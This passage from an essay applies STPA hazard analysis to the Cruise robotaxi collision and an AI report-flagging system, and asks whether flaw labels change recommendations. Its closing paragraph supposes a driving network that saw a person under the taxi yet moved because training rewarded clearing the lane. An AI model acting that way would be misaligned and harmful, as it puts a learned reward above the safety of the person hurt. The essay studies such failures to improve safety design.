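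The developers would probably not have discovered a wrong assumption from road experience in time. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven a little over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions by then was about 0.05 to 0.5. The developers would have needed simulations or a hazard analysis to find the problem before a collision.

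Leveson's account of the Moerdijk explosion shows how to investigate such an assumption. The changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, though without an explosion. Leveson asks whether these incidents were missing from the company's safety records, whether the designers failed to look them up, or whether they knew about them and thought they did not apply to their plant. Each problem would need a different fix. Investigators could ask Cruise's developers the same questions about earlier collisions and simulations in which a pedestrian was low on the ground.

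Some analyses of AI systems focus on the developers' process model. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) examines software that reads managers' weekly reports and flags risks that could affect several customers. In one of its control loops, the developer is the controller, the tuning of the language model is the controlled process, and the tuning criteria are the control action. The process model is the false-positive rate the system has achieved, meaning how often it flags something that isn't a risk. If the developer has the wrong figure for this rate, the flaw is in the developer's process model and isn't evidence of what the network represents.

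### Whether the label matters

One could object that this sorting is unnecessary, since Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that mislabelling a control action as feedback usually changes little, because a later step of STPA finds the same scenario. For example, the recall report on the Cruise collision describes the collision software as choosing the response, so its output is a control action. Exponent describes the software as determining where the impact was, which makes its output feedback for the planning software. Under either label, an analyst who asks why the output was wrong finds the poor lidar view and the inaccurate track.

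Crombie and Byrne's counts may provide some support for the objection. They report 69 scenarios that explain unsafe control actions in the language-processing system:

- 39 concern a faulty control algorithm, an unsafe input from another controller or a failure of the controller
- 19 concern process-model flaws
- 25 concern inadequate feedback

These numbers add up to 83, not 69, and Crombie and Byrne do not explain the extra 14. The numbers for their other 86 scenarios, in which a control action isn't carried out properly or something goes wrong in the controlled process, do add up (23 + 33 + 30). The discrepancy may be an error, or they may have counted 14 scenarios under both process-model flaws and feedback. If they counted these twice, 14 of the 19 process-model flaws also involved inadequate feedback, and an analyst could have used either label for them.

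The counts do not show how common each kind of flaw is. The first group has 39 scenarios because three were postulated for each of 13 control loops. Crombie and Byrne report "over 100" mitigations for at least 155 scenarios. If the actual number of mitigations is close to 100, some scenarios must share one, which would be further evidence that different labels can lead to the same recommendation.

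A stricter test is to ask what each label would lead an analyst to recommend if the analysis stopped there.

| Label for the Cruise collision | Likely first recommendation |
|---|---|
| Wrong feedback | Add sensors that cover the area close to the bumper and under the taxi |
| Misinterpreted feedback | Use the side camera and the pedestrian's earlier track to locate the impact |
| Process model wrong from the beginning | Correct the map and check it regularly |
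| Flawed control algorithm | Keep the taxi still after it hits a person until a remote operator approves |

The recommendations differ, as did the real ones. Cruise's recall remedy was an update to the collision software. Koopman called for a remote check before any further movement and for software that can cope with map errors, because such errors are inevitable. Cruise may have made other changes that the recall report did not need to mention. Still, Cruise and Koopman agreed about most of the facts but proposed changes to different parts of the control loop.

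Leveson and Thomas's argument depends on a later step catching what an earlier one missed. An STPA team examines many possible scenarios, so it will probably come across the same problem again. Accident investigators have only one sequence of events to explain and may stop at the first plausible label. Filling in the fields for the route, the rival explanation and the design decision gives them that later step. When they can fill in all three, as they largely can for the Cruise taxi, the label adds little to what the fields already record.

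The label can matter more for the imagined network because the investigators don't know which explanation is right. If they call the accident a process-model flaw, the developers will probably add training scenes with people under vehicles. But if the network did represent the person and moved because training rewarded it for clearing the lane, those scenes may not help until the developers change the reward. A separate program that keeps the taxi still after any impact until a remote operator approves movement would guard against either flaw. The company could introduce it before the investigators agree on a label, but the taxi would then block traffic after minor collisions, which the pull-over was designed to avoid.
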